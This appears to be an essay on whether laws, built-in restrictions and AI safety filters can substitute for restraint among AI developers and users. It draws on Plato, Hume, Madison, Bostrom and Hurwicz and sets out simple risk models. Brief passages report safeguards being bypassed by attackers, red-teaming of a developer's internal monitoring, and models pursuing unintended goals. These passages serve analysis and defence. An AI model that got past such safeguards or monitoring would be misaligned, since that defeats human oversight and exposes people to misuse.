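# External limits and internal restraint in powerful AI: can one replace the other?

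## Three places where a limit on a powerful tool can sit

People rarely rely on a single check for a tool that can do serious harm. Governments outlaw harmful uses, and manufacturers design some tools so that certain uses are hard or impossible. A good deal of safety also comes from most owners not wanting to hurt anyone. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become such a tool. A system that writes working software can also write malicious code, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack. Much of the argument over governing AI is about how far laws and technical restrictions can go, and whether they could ever do enough that the character of the people who build and use AI no longer matters.

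An external limit restricts what someone can do with a tool, whether or not they want to hold back. Internal restraint is a developer's or user's willingness to leave a capability unused, whether from conscience, habit, professional norms or company culture. A lock inside a machine is still an external limit, because it works even on a user who doesn't want it to.

### Speed laws, speed governors and careful drivers

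A car's speed can be limited in all three places at once. The speed limit on a road is an institutional limit, meaning an external limit maintained by a body such as a legislature, regulator, court, auditor or treaty organisation. It works mostly through the threat of a fine, so a driver can still break it and pay later. A speed governor, which cuts the engine's power above a set speed, is a built-in restriction, meaning an external limit that sits in the tool itself. A driver who slows down past a school for the children's sake shows internal restraint, and would slow down even without police or a governor.

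Residents of Cincinnati argued over these options a century ago. Traffic deaths were mounting and motorists generally ignored the speed limits, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. In June 1922 a citizens' committee announced a petition for an ordinance requiring a governor that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles per hour. Dawid (2012), in *Traffic Fatalities*, connects the ballot measure that followed in 1923 to residents' outrage at the number of children drivers had killed. Voters rejected it. The petitioners had given up on drivers' care and the existing law, but they still needed a new law to get the governors into the cars, and built-in restrictions often depend on an institution in this way.

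From the outside, it can be hard to tell which check is at work. The French sociologist Bruno Latour illustrates this with a seat belt in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992). He describes a morning when he wanted to drive unbelted but gave in after twenty seconds of the car's alarm. He then imagines two extremes, a driver who buckles up purely from habit and a car whose sensor keeps the engine from starting until the belt is on. A police officer at the roadside would see a belted driver in a moving car in both cases, and could tell them apart only if someone removed the sensor.

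A fourth kind of limit, the natural limit, is an external one that nobody imposed. Physics, cost or the scarcity of a needed material sets it. Air resistance and engine size, for example, stop a family car from going 400 miles per hour. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called such facts "architecture" and counted them among the forces that regulate behaviour, along with law, social norms and the market. The summary *Lessig's Thesis* remarks that people often overlook architecture in the physical world because it is largely fixed. For the same reason, nobody is in charge of it, so if an invention removes a natural limit, no official has the job of replacing it.

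The most important example for AI is weapons. A model can supply details about a pathogen and expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker still has to get the materials and make them work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says it is difficult to judge how much such material barriers still hinder attackers.

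### One model, from training to use

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models, is an American frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Models of this class go through the stages that Bengio and colleagues describe. Developers first collect and clean the training data, and at this stage they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions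 of dollars.

At this stage the model has no users, and few people could stop a dangerous one. The company's leaders can decline to start the training run, or halt it. Engineers can object, refuse the work or go to the authorities. Some developers rent computing power, and the firm that owns the chips could cut them off. A government can step in if it has a law that covers training.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes two ways developers might slow down. One company can do it alone, for instance by building a lead over its rivals and using that time for safety work, or several can do it together, through an agreement or because a regulator makes them. A company acting alone needs nobody's consent, but it has only as much time as its lead gives it, and its rivals carry on if it drops out of the race. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We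 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on having developers who are "willing (or required)" to stop it going further if they see signs of trouble. Willingness to stop is internal restraint, while a regulator's requirement to stop is an institutional limit.

After pre-training, the developer refines the model by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising those it does not. At this stage the model can learn to refuse requests such as one for help with a weapon. Refusal training is a safeguard, meaning a measure intended to keep an AI system from causing harm. Users encounter it as a built-in restriction, but it is the developer's decision, and the staff who trained the refusals in can also train them out.

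A developer is usually the first user of its own most capable model, and for a while the only one. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that develop them before anyone else has access. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, this internal work consists of AI research, writing the code that trains other models, generating training data, and testing models for safety. Anthropic's staff used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, widely in the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used their coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

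Outsiders see little of this stage. Charnock and colleagues list misuse by company insiders among the dangers, along with theft of the model and the model pursuing goals that nobody intended. The people who could stop a dangerous use are mostly colleagues, managers and whoever runs the internal monitoring. A few outsiders do get access. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Amodei wants to make such access permanent by embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Some laws now address internal use too. California's, for example, requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks from it.

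Before release, the developer builds a system around the model. This system may include a filter, which is a separate component that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. It may also include software that turns the model into an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. A user who hands a long task to an agent is no longer there to have second thoughts at each step.

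Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how much depends on this outer layer. The two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone may use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a verification programme.

A government can also intervene after release. On 12 June 2026 the United States directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The order could work because Anthropic had kept the weights and let customers reach the models only through its own service.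 The same order would not work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, then run and alter them without the developer's service.

The user comes last in the chain, and users vary widely. Bengio and colleagues count almost a billion people who were using general-purpose AI in daily life at the start of 2026. Companies use it too, and some build products for their own customers on another firm's model, so they can also install a filter or leave it out. Other users include criminal groups and attackers with ties to states. A state is an unusual user because the institutions that limit everyone else are part of it. Carlsmith points out that no international body does what a national government does at home, though treaties and inspection agencies do some of it.

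### What it would take to replace restraint

A limit is a substitute for restraint if risk stays just as low when people lose their restraint but the limit remains. The two are complements if each works better when the other is present. Invented figures for serious crashes per year among 1,000 drivers illustrate the difference.

| | Governor nobody can remove | Governor some owners remove | Speed law with few police |
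|---|---|---|---|
| Careless drivers, no limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Careful drivers, no limit | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Careless drivers, with the limit | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Careful drivers, with the limit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The governor that nobody can remove is a substitute for careful driving, because once it is in the car, careful and careless drivers crash equally often. The thinly policed speed law is a complement to careful driving. It prevents 9 crashes among careful drivers, who want to know the safe speed and keep to it, but only 2 among careless drivers, who ignore it. The removable governor is neither a full substitute nor a complement. It prevents more crashes among careless drivers (12) than among careful ones (9), so it partly duplicates the driver's own care, but careless drivers still have 5 more crashes a year than careful ones.

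Let r(L, C) be the risk, where L is 1 if the limit is present and 0 if not, and C is 1 or 0 in the same way for restraint. The limit is a substitute for restraint if, with the limit in place, risk is no higher without restraint than with it, so r(1,0) ≤ r(1,1). The two are complements if the limit lowers risk by more when restraint is present, so r(0,1) − r(1,1) > r(0,0) − r(1,0). If restraint never raises risk, a limit can't be both a substitute and a complement.

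The table assumes that a limit doesn't change the drivers themselves. But rules, fines and controls sometimes weaken people's own motives to behave well, an effect known as crowding out. When that happens, a new limit also makes some drivers less careful of their own accord, which moves them from the second row of the table to the third.

It also matters whose restraint is missing. Latour also tells a story about this, in which visitors to a Paris building kept leaving a door open in winter. The managers could try to train hundreds of visitors to shut it, or they could hire a porter and train only him. The building would then stay warm whatever the visitors' manners, as long as the porter did his job. Similarly, refusal training might substitute for restraint in a model's users without replacing it in the developer.

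### Coverage, robustness and independence

Three tests identify the ways a limit can fall short as a substitute. The first is coverage, the share of people and routes to a capability that the limit reaches. A company's filter on its own servers may stop every dangerous request sent there, but it does not affect someone running a comparable open-weight model at home. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where no one is monitoring.

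Robustness is how well a limit holds against people who try to get past it. Latour's ignition sensor is not robust. In his telling, he is so irritated at being forced to behave that he has his mechanic disconnect it. AI safeguards can also be bypassed. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update (2025) reported that, given ten tries, sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time.

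A limit is independent if it still holds when the people who enforce it lack restraint. Natural limits pass this test because nobody has to enforce them. The porter fails it, since he may be reliable for two months and then fall asleep at his post. A developer's own filter fails it too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August 2026. The company wanted to stop turning away harmless questions, and it still blocked work, such as virology and toxicology, that could help make a weapon as well as a cure. The motive was reasonable and the change may well have been right, but the filter could not have stopped a less scrupulous developer from removing the other 15% as well.

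## What philosophers and political theorists have argued

### The ring of Gyges

The question of whether people would behave well without outside checks is much older than AI. Plato raises it in the second book of *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, through the story of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. Gyges finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

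Plato's brother Glaucon tells the story to Socrates and asks him to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ring removes any risk of getting caught or stopped, and changes nothing else about the man who wears it.
2. With the ring on, the just man would steal and kill as freely as the unjust man.
3. So only that risk kept the just man honest, and people are just because they have to be.

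Glaucon doesn't believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it. He links it to a common account of where laws come from. People would like to wrong others, but they dread being wronged even more, and most can't do the first without risking the second. So they agree not to wrong each other. On this account, anyone strong enough to refuse the agreement would be mad to accept it.

In the notation of the previous section, Glaucon claims that r(0,1) = r(0,0), meaning that without an external limit, restraint makes no difference to risk. The logic is fine, since removing one thing and seeing what changes is a fair way to learn its effect, but the second premise is weak. Nobody has tested it on a just man, and the only person in the story who wears the ring is Gyges, who was not chosen for his honesty. The premise also covers everyone, so a single exception defeats it. Plato's other brother,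 Adeimantus, tries to strengthen the case but allows exceptions, such as a person with a god-given hatred of injustice.

Even if only some people would abuse the ring, it would be reckless to hand out rings on trust when nobody can tell who those people are. Glaucon explains why it is hard to tell. A man known to be just collects the rewards of his reputation, so his conduct doesn't show whether he cares about justice or about the rewards. Glaucon says you would have to take away his good name and see whether he stayed just while everyone thought him unjust. An AI company that behaves well in front of regulators, customers and journalists is hard to judge for the same reason, because fear of the consequences could produce the same record as restraint.

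Socrates' answer, which takes up most of the remaining books, is that justice is a healthy order among the parts of the soul and that a tyrant who can take whatever he wants is a slave to his appetites. He concludes that a person has reason to be just with or without the ring. Even if he is right that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, people may not know it or act on it. Adeimantus describes how character would replace external limits if they did. If everyone had learned from childhood that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, people would not need to guard against each other, because each would be "his own watchman".

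### Constitutions designed for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. He reasoned that citizens are not safe if their safety depends on their rulers' goodwill. The designer should therefore arrange the offices of state so that even a knave serves the public when he pursues his own interest.

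Hume found it strange that this maxim should be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He offered two explanations. Honour restrains most individuals, but less so in a large group, because a man's own party will applaud whatever helps the party and he soon learns to ignore everyone else. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways just over half the members, the whole body acts as if none of them were honest. Both effects could occur inside an AI company, even if everyone there would individually be reluctant to release a dangerous model. Their colleagues' approval can weaken that reluctance, and those who still object may be outnumbered.

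Hume's own example doesn't fully fit the maxim. The House of Commons controlled public money, and the royal veto had become little more than a formality, so the Commons could have taken over every other part of the government. In Hume's view it held back because the crown could reward restraint with the many offices it had to give. But he wrote that the crown prevailed when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". So even in an example meant to show self-interest restraining power, members who weren't seeking an office also helped. Hume also admitted that the balance shifted with the ambition and ability of whoever held the crown's power.

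Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay and used it in America. His ally James Madison made the fuller case in *The Federalist 51* (1788), part of a series of essays in favour of the proposed United States Constitution. Madison started from the problem that a written division of powers does not enforce itself. He argued that people need government, and governments need controls, because neither the governed nor those who govern are angels. Each branch must therefore have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he described a general policy of using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives". He thought a well-built limit could substitute for restraint in the people who hold office.

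For this to work, Madison argued, the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. Each branch must also be strong enough to defend itself. He conceded that the branches could not be made equally able to do so, because the legislature dominates in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers. He did not think an absolute presidential veto would be enough, since a president might lack the firmness to use it or might abuse it.

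AI companies are rivals too, but they don't check each other in this way. A legislature can refuse a president money. A company that sees a competitor train a dangerous model usually has no power to stop it, and may find that its best commercial response is to train one as well. (The race models in the next section work out when that happens.)

A week after *Federalist 51*, Madison answered critics who thought a House of Representatives with 65 members was too small to trust. He wrote in *Federalist, no. 55* that he could not imagine Americans choosing 65 or 100 men bent on tyranny and then re-electing them every two years. The wartime Congress, he noted, had met in secret with fewer checks on it and had not betrayed the country. He argued that people are bad enough to need watching but also have qualities that deserve confidence, and that republican government presupposes more of those qualities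 than any other form does. In June he went further at Virginia's ratifying convention, saying in a speech excerpted as *Is there no virtue among us* that "no theoretical checks" could make the people secure if they had no virtue.

Madison's two statements don't quite contradict each other, because they are about different people. *Federalist 51* deals with the motives of officials. In the Virginia speech, Madison said that Americans would rely on the virtue of the voters who chose their rulers, rather than on the virtue of the rulers themselves. Unlike Latour's managers, who relied on a porter, Madison moved the need for virtue from a few people to many, but his system still depended on it.

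### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Madison's checks work on officials, who need other people's cooperation to do much harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology let people cause enormous destruction without anyone's cooperation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

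Bostrom's main illustration changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the method secret, but few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments then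 survive by using informants, police raids and executions. In his pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, at some point it will produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

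- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

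Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't argue that it is true. He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the damage would happen.

| Type | Example | How the devastation happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Very many people gain the means, and a few of them use it | Preventive policing in every state |
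| 2a | "Safe first strike", in which the nuclear power that attacks first survives almost unharmed | A few powerful actors have a strong incentive to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | A great many people each do slight damage because it pays | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Nobody intends harm, but the technology carries a hidden risk | More caution, provided that later users are cautious too |

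The harder an attack is to carry out, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in its default condition.

Bostrom considers changing people's motives as a remedy and finds it weak against the first type. If one person is enough to cause the disaster, the apocalyptic residual (the people who would use the weapon) has to shrink to zero. He estimates that even halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require. A short calculation gives similar figures. Suppose the residual contains R people and N attackers are enough to devastate civilisation.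 If N is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten from 1 up to some large number, the chance that R is enough is proportional to log R. Halving R then cuts the risk by a fraction log 2 / log R, which is 10% when R is 1,000 and 5% when R is a million. This result depends on the wide uncertainty about N. If devastation were known to take 400 attackers and there were 500, halving their number would prevent it.

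In Bostrom's scenario of worse global warming, half the population would be tempted to do something damaging for a gain of perhaps 1% of income. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the gain reached 2%, that would avert disaster only if the gain on offer was between 1% and 2%.

Bostrom is more hopeful when few people hold the power. Shifting the attitudes of two or three states could make the possibility of a safe first strike much less alarming, and screening the staff of a few laboratories could gain several years before a dangerous technique becomes easy. His argument is a good reason not to count on restraint among everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker reason to dismiss restraint in the few companies that train the most capable models. He gives a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible case of type 2a, in which the leading developer must either launch before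 its system is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

Bostrom also rejects the other general remedies, because stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, secrets leak or get rediscovered, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, AI software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop states from opting out and from using such weapons themselves.

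The Panopticon Bostrom describes is designed for coverage and would do very well on it, but it does badly on independence because whoever ran it could use it to crush any opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that such a system could require permission from several independent parties before it would operate, which is close to Madison's approach. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve that in practice and whether, overall, the gain in safety would be worth the danger.

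### Two replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog Overcoming Bias that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new dangers. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, and said he had not yet seen a data series showing it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the theoretical lethality of weapons. Sandberg found that total lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

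Those support teams are an easily overlooked safeguard, because when a weapon takes hundreds of people to build and operate, any of them could refuse or warn someone. AI agents that could do the team's work would remove that safeguard, and figures that end in 2018 can't show whether this is happening. A flat trend also can't rule out a sudden discovery, which the urn is meant to illustrate. Hanson's more general warning that extreme cases make bad law is harder to dismiss, because an unlikely catastrophe can seem to justify almost any power, including powers that could themselves cause a catastrophe.

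Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute takes the danger more seriously but doubts the remedy. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is. He thinks many people who work on technology simply assume the friendly hypothesis. One common argument for it is that an easy route to mass destruction would already have arisen by chance. Nielsen replies that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can search in the right place.

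Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating, to show how well hidden a danger could be. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so one intense spark with a little added oxygen might burn up the surface. He hasn't done the detailed calculations. The example shows that a world with such a hidden danger is conceivable, but not how likely Earth is to be one.

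Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plans while protecting liberties at least as well as today's societies do. He is somewhat encouraged by how little people have tried to do this, since most existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight. He also objects to relying on provably safe AI, because it works only if good actors build the AI. A surveillance system would likewise have to avoid depending on its builders' good intentions. Like Hume, he doesn't want safety to rest on altruism alone, and he suggests giving companies a financial reason to be careful, perhaps through a tax on AI dangers.

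### Responsibility and moral enhancement

The philosopher Hans Jonas focused on the people who hold power. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a 1972 lecture, he argued that modern technology had outgrown earlier ethics. He accepted that the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still held between neighbours, but argued that a growing share of human action was now collective, and that its scale and consequences were new. In a later essay (1981), he concluded that responsibility moves to the centre of ethics because these actions have such large effects and reach so far into the future. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* makes this a rule of conduct, which Theis, in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, summarises as acting so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth.

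Jonas's argument also assumes that people are responsible for whatever their power can affect. Most people already accept this in ordinary life, where a surgeon has duties that a bystander lacks. It follows that a frontier developer has more responsibility than a user of its model, and that its duties grow as its systems become more capable. But Jonas's argument concerns what powerful people ought to do, and they may not do it. The problem is worse when thousands of people contribute to a model, because each can regard the result as somebody else's doing. Jonas addressed his rule to public policy more than to private conduct, so his case for responsibility also depends on institutions.

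In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed improving human character directly. They argued that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care about their relatives and neighbours, discount the distant future, and feel little more for a thousand victims than for one. Technology has given them the power to harm distant strangers and future generations, and it is generally easier to do great harm than equally great good. Democracies won't correct for these moral limits on their own, because voters have them too. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral education is probably too slow by itself, and that scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They did not claim that safe and effective treatments already existed.

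John Harris, a fellow bioethicist, objected that this would threaten people's freedom to do wrong. Drawing on Milton, he argued that virtue requires that freedom. He also doubted that adjusting emotions could make people more moral, since the same anger or aversion can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Telling these situations apart takes reasoning, so he favored education and better thinking.

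Persson and Savulescu answered that a person with stronger moral motives would be as free as today's decent people, who could commit terrible crimes but don't want to. This reply counters the claim that any such treatment destroys freedom. They then imagined a "God Machine" that reads people's intentions and changes them just before anyone commits a grave wrong. Such a machine would be an external limit, even though it acts inside the head. They granted that it would take away the freedom to commit such wrongs, but thought the loss might be worth it.

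If the treatment is meant to replace or strengthen limits on technology, reaching the people who need it is a bigger problem than protecting freedom. A voluntary treatment would miss the people Bostrom worries about, and a compulsory one would need a powerful institution to impose it. In a note that cites *Unfit for the Future*, Bostrom suggests an indirect benefit. If many people became slightly more benevolent, they might support stronger governance, which would make character and institutions complements. Persson and Savulescu recognised a further difficulty, that the people who would have to develop and administer the treatments wisely need them too.

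### Who guards the guardians?

The same difficulty affects every external limit that people maintain, because whoever writes or enforces the rule may be a knave. A second guard can watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second, and so on without end. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives. In the third book of *The Republic*, Glaucon agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard, although in the second book he had argued that nobody could be trusted with a ring of invisibility.

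Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on the design of rules and institutions. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, he distinguished the game lawmakers want people to play, which contains only legal moves, from the "true game", which also contains the illegal ones. Economists often call a set of rules self-enforcing when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but Hurwicz pointed out that they usually check only the legal moves. A player who can't gain by any of those may still gain by cheating, so somebody must make cheating less attractive than obeying.

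He nevertheless thought that the chain of guards could end in several ways. Some physical devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, but he considered these the least important. Voters can watch the people at the top and remove a corrupt official, which gives the next one a selfish reason to stay honest. Ambition can also motivate officials to expose corruption. In one of his examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. They didn't have to be good people to do this, because the arrests advanced their own careers.

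Hurwicz also described guards arranged in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched keeps each of them honest. It may not if they can collude. Suppose the treasure is worth 90 and the guards could steal it together and take 30 each. A guard who steals while the other two are honest gets caught, so each does better by staying honest. But if the other two have already joined the theft, a guard gains by exposing them only if the reward is worth more than 30, and someone outside the circle has to pay it. The same three guards can therefore end up all honest or all stealing. Hurwicz himself noted the general problem that a normally law-abiding person may no longer find it worthwhile to obey the law when everyone else breaks it.

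One solution is a guard who wouldn't steal no matter what he stood to gain. Hurwicz used the term "intervenors" for people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He believed that they were rare but real, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. He insisted that rules can sometimes work without intervenors, and the sting operation is an example. But it depended on officials who could expect a promotion for exposing corruption, and so on superiors or a public who would reward them. Hurwicz also conceded that some rules can't work in some societies because of what people there want, and gave Prohibition as a possible example.

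A limit can hold even if some guards lack good character, as long as the guards don't all profit from the same breach and someone outside can find out and act. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI. Voters can remove a minister who oversees a regulator, but they can't vote out a company's chief executive, and they see little of what happens inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help outsiders see more. Madison's conditions would apply to them too, so the company they watch should not choose them or control their pay.

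## What simple models predict

Part of the disagreement about character and rules is quantitative. The larger the share of would-be wrongdoers who can get around a limit, the more restraint matters. Simple models show how such quantities combine and which assumptions determine the result, though they can't supply the real values.

### A billion users and one filter

Suppose that N people have access to an AI capability and that a share m of them would use it to attempt grave harm in a given year. An unblocked attempt succeeds with probability s, and a limit, such as a filter, blocks a share b of attempts. The expected number of disasters a year, meaning the average over many such years, is

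N × m × s × (1 − b).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1 billion people (N), one in a million of them attempts to cause a disaster each year (m), and 1% of attempts succeed if nothing blocks them (s). That gives 1,000 attempts and 10 disasters a year. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts would cut this to 0.1 disasters a year, or one a decade.

Restraint lowers m, and a better filter lowers 1 − b. Because the formula multiplies the two, halving either one cuts the result from 0.1 to 0.05. Raising b from 99% to 99.5% through engineering therefore does as much good as halving the number of would-be attackers through moral change, and the engineering looks easier.

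The comparison changes if some attempts never meet the filter. Let u be the share that goes by an outside route, such as an open-weight model a few months behind the best. The formula becomes

N × m × s × [u + (1 − u)(1 − b)].

With u at 10%, 100 of the 1,000 attackers take the outside route and cause an average of 1 disaster a year. The other 900 face the filter, and the 9 who get past it add an average of 0.09 disasters a year.

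| | Expected disasters, no outside route | Expected disasters, 10% outside |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 |
| Filter blocks 99% | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| Filter blocks 99.5% | 0.05 | 1.045 |
| Filter blocks 99%, half as many attackers | 0.05 | 0.545 |
| Filter blocks 99%, half as many attempts go outside | – | 0.595 |
| Filter blocks everything it meets | 0 | 1 |

Even a perfect filter leaves 1 disaster a year in the right-hand column. To reduce that number further, people have to lower m through restraint, u through wider coverage, or s through better defences, such as vaccines and patched software. Halving the filter's misses now removes only 4% of the risk, while halving the number of attackers still removes half.

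A limit might also weaken people's own motives for restraint, an effect called crowding out that later experiments test. To cancel the filter's whole benefit, this effect would have to multiply m by about 9 (10 / 1.09). If m doubled, there would be 2.18 disasters a year, twice as many as with the filter and no crowding out, but far fewer than the 10 without a filter.

In these results, b is the same for every attacker. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead measure a safeguard by how long it takes to evade. A developer pays a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, and records how long they need to get harmful requests answered. The developer then compares that time with estimates of how long novice attackers would persist. For example, a safeguard that takes a month to evade stops an attacker who would give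 up after three weeks, but not one who would keep trying for a year.

Suppose the filter stops 990 half-hearted attackers out of the thousand, and the 10 most determined get through. If moral education wins over 500 of the half-hearted ones, m halves, but the same 10 still get through and the expected number of disasters stays at 0.1. Restraint helps here only if it reaches determined attackers or those who use the outside route. Bostrom's doubt about changing the motives of the "apocalyptic residual" rests on the same difficulty.

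### When one failure is enough

The expected number of disasters can mislead when a single disaster would end civilisation. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) assumes that E people or groups each control a means of ending civilisation, and that each uses it with probability P in any year. Civilisation then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y), and its median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

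As a rough guide to E, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts the median survival time at 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague. If making the plague cost $1 billion, that cost would act as a natural limit. Only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would rise to 251 years.

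The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If P were a thousand times smaller, 3.8 years would become 3,800. The average also obscures the worst case. Sotos notes that if a single person acquires the skill in order to use it, everyone else's reluctance is irrelevant.

The same arithmetic applies to a few AI developers if any one of them could cause the disaster. Suppose each holds back from a dangerous step with 90% probability, independently of the others. Five developers all hold back with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and ten do so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For all ten to hold back with 90% probability, each would have to do so with about 99% probability.

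The model can also include a regulator that stops 80% of the developers who try to go ahead. With five developers, restraint alone leaves a 41% chance that at least one takes the step. The regulator alone, with no restraint, leaves a 67% chance, and the two together leave about 10%.

These figures depend on the developers deciding independently. If they all reasoned alike and always made the same choice, the chance that they all held back would be 90%, however many there were. Real developers also react to one another, and a company that would have waited may go ahead because it expects a rival to.

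### A race to build the first powerful AI

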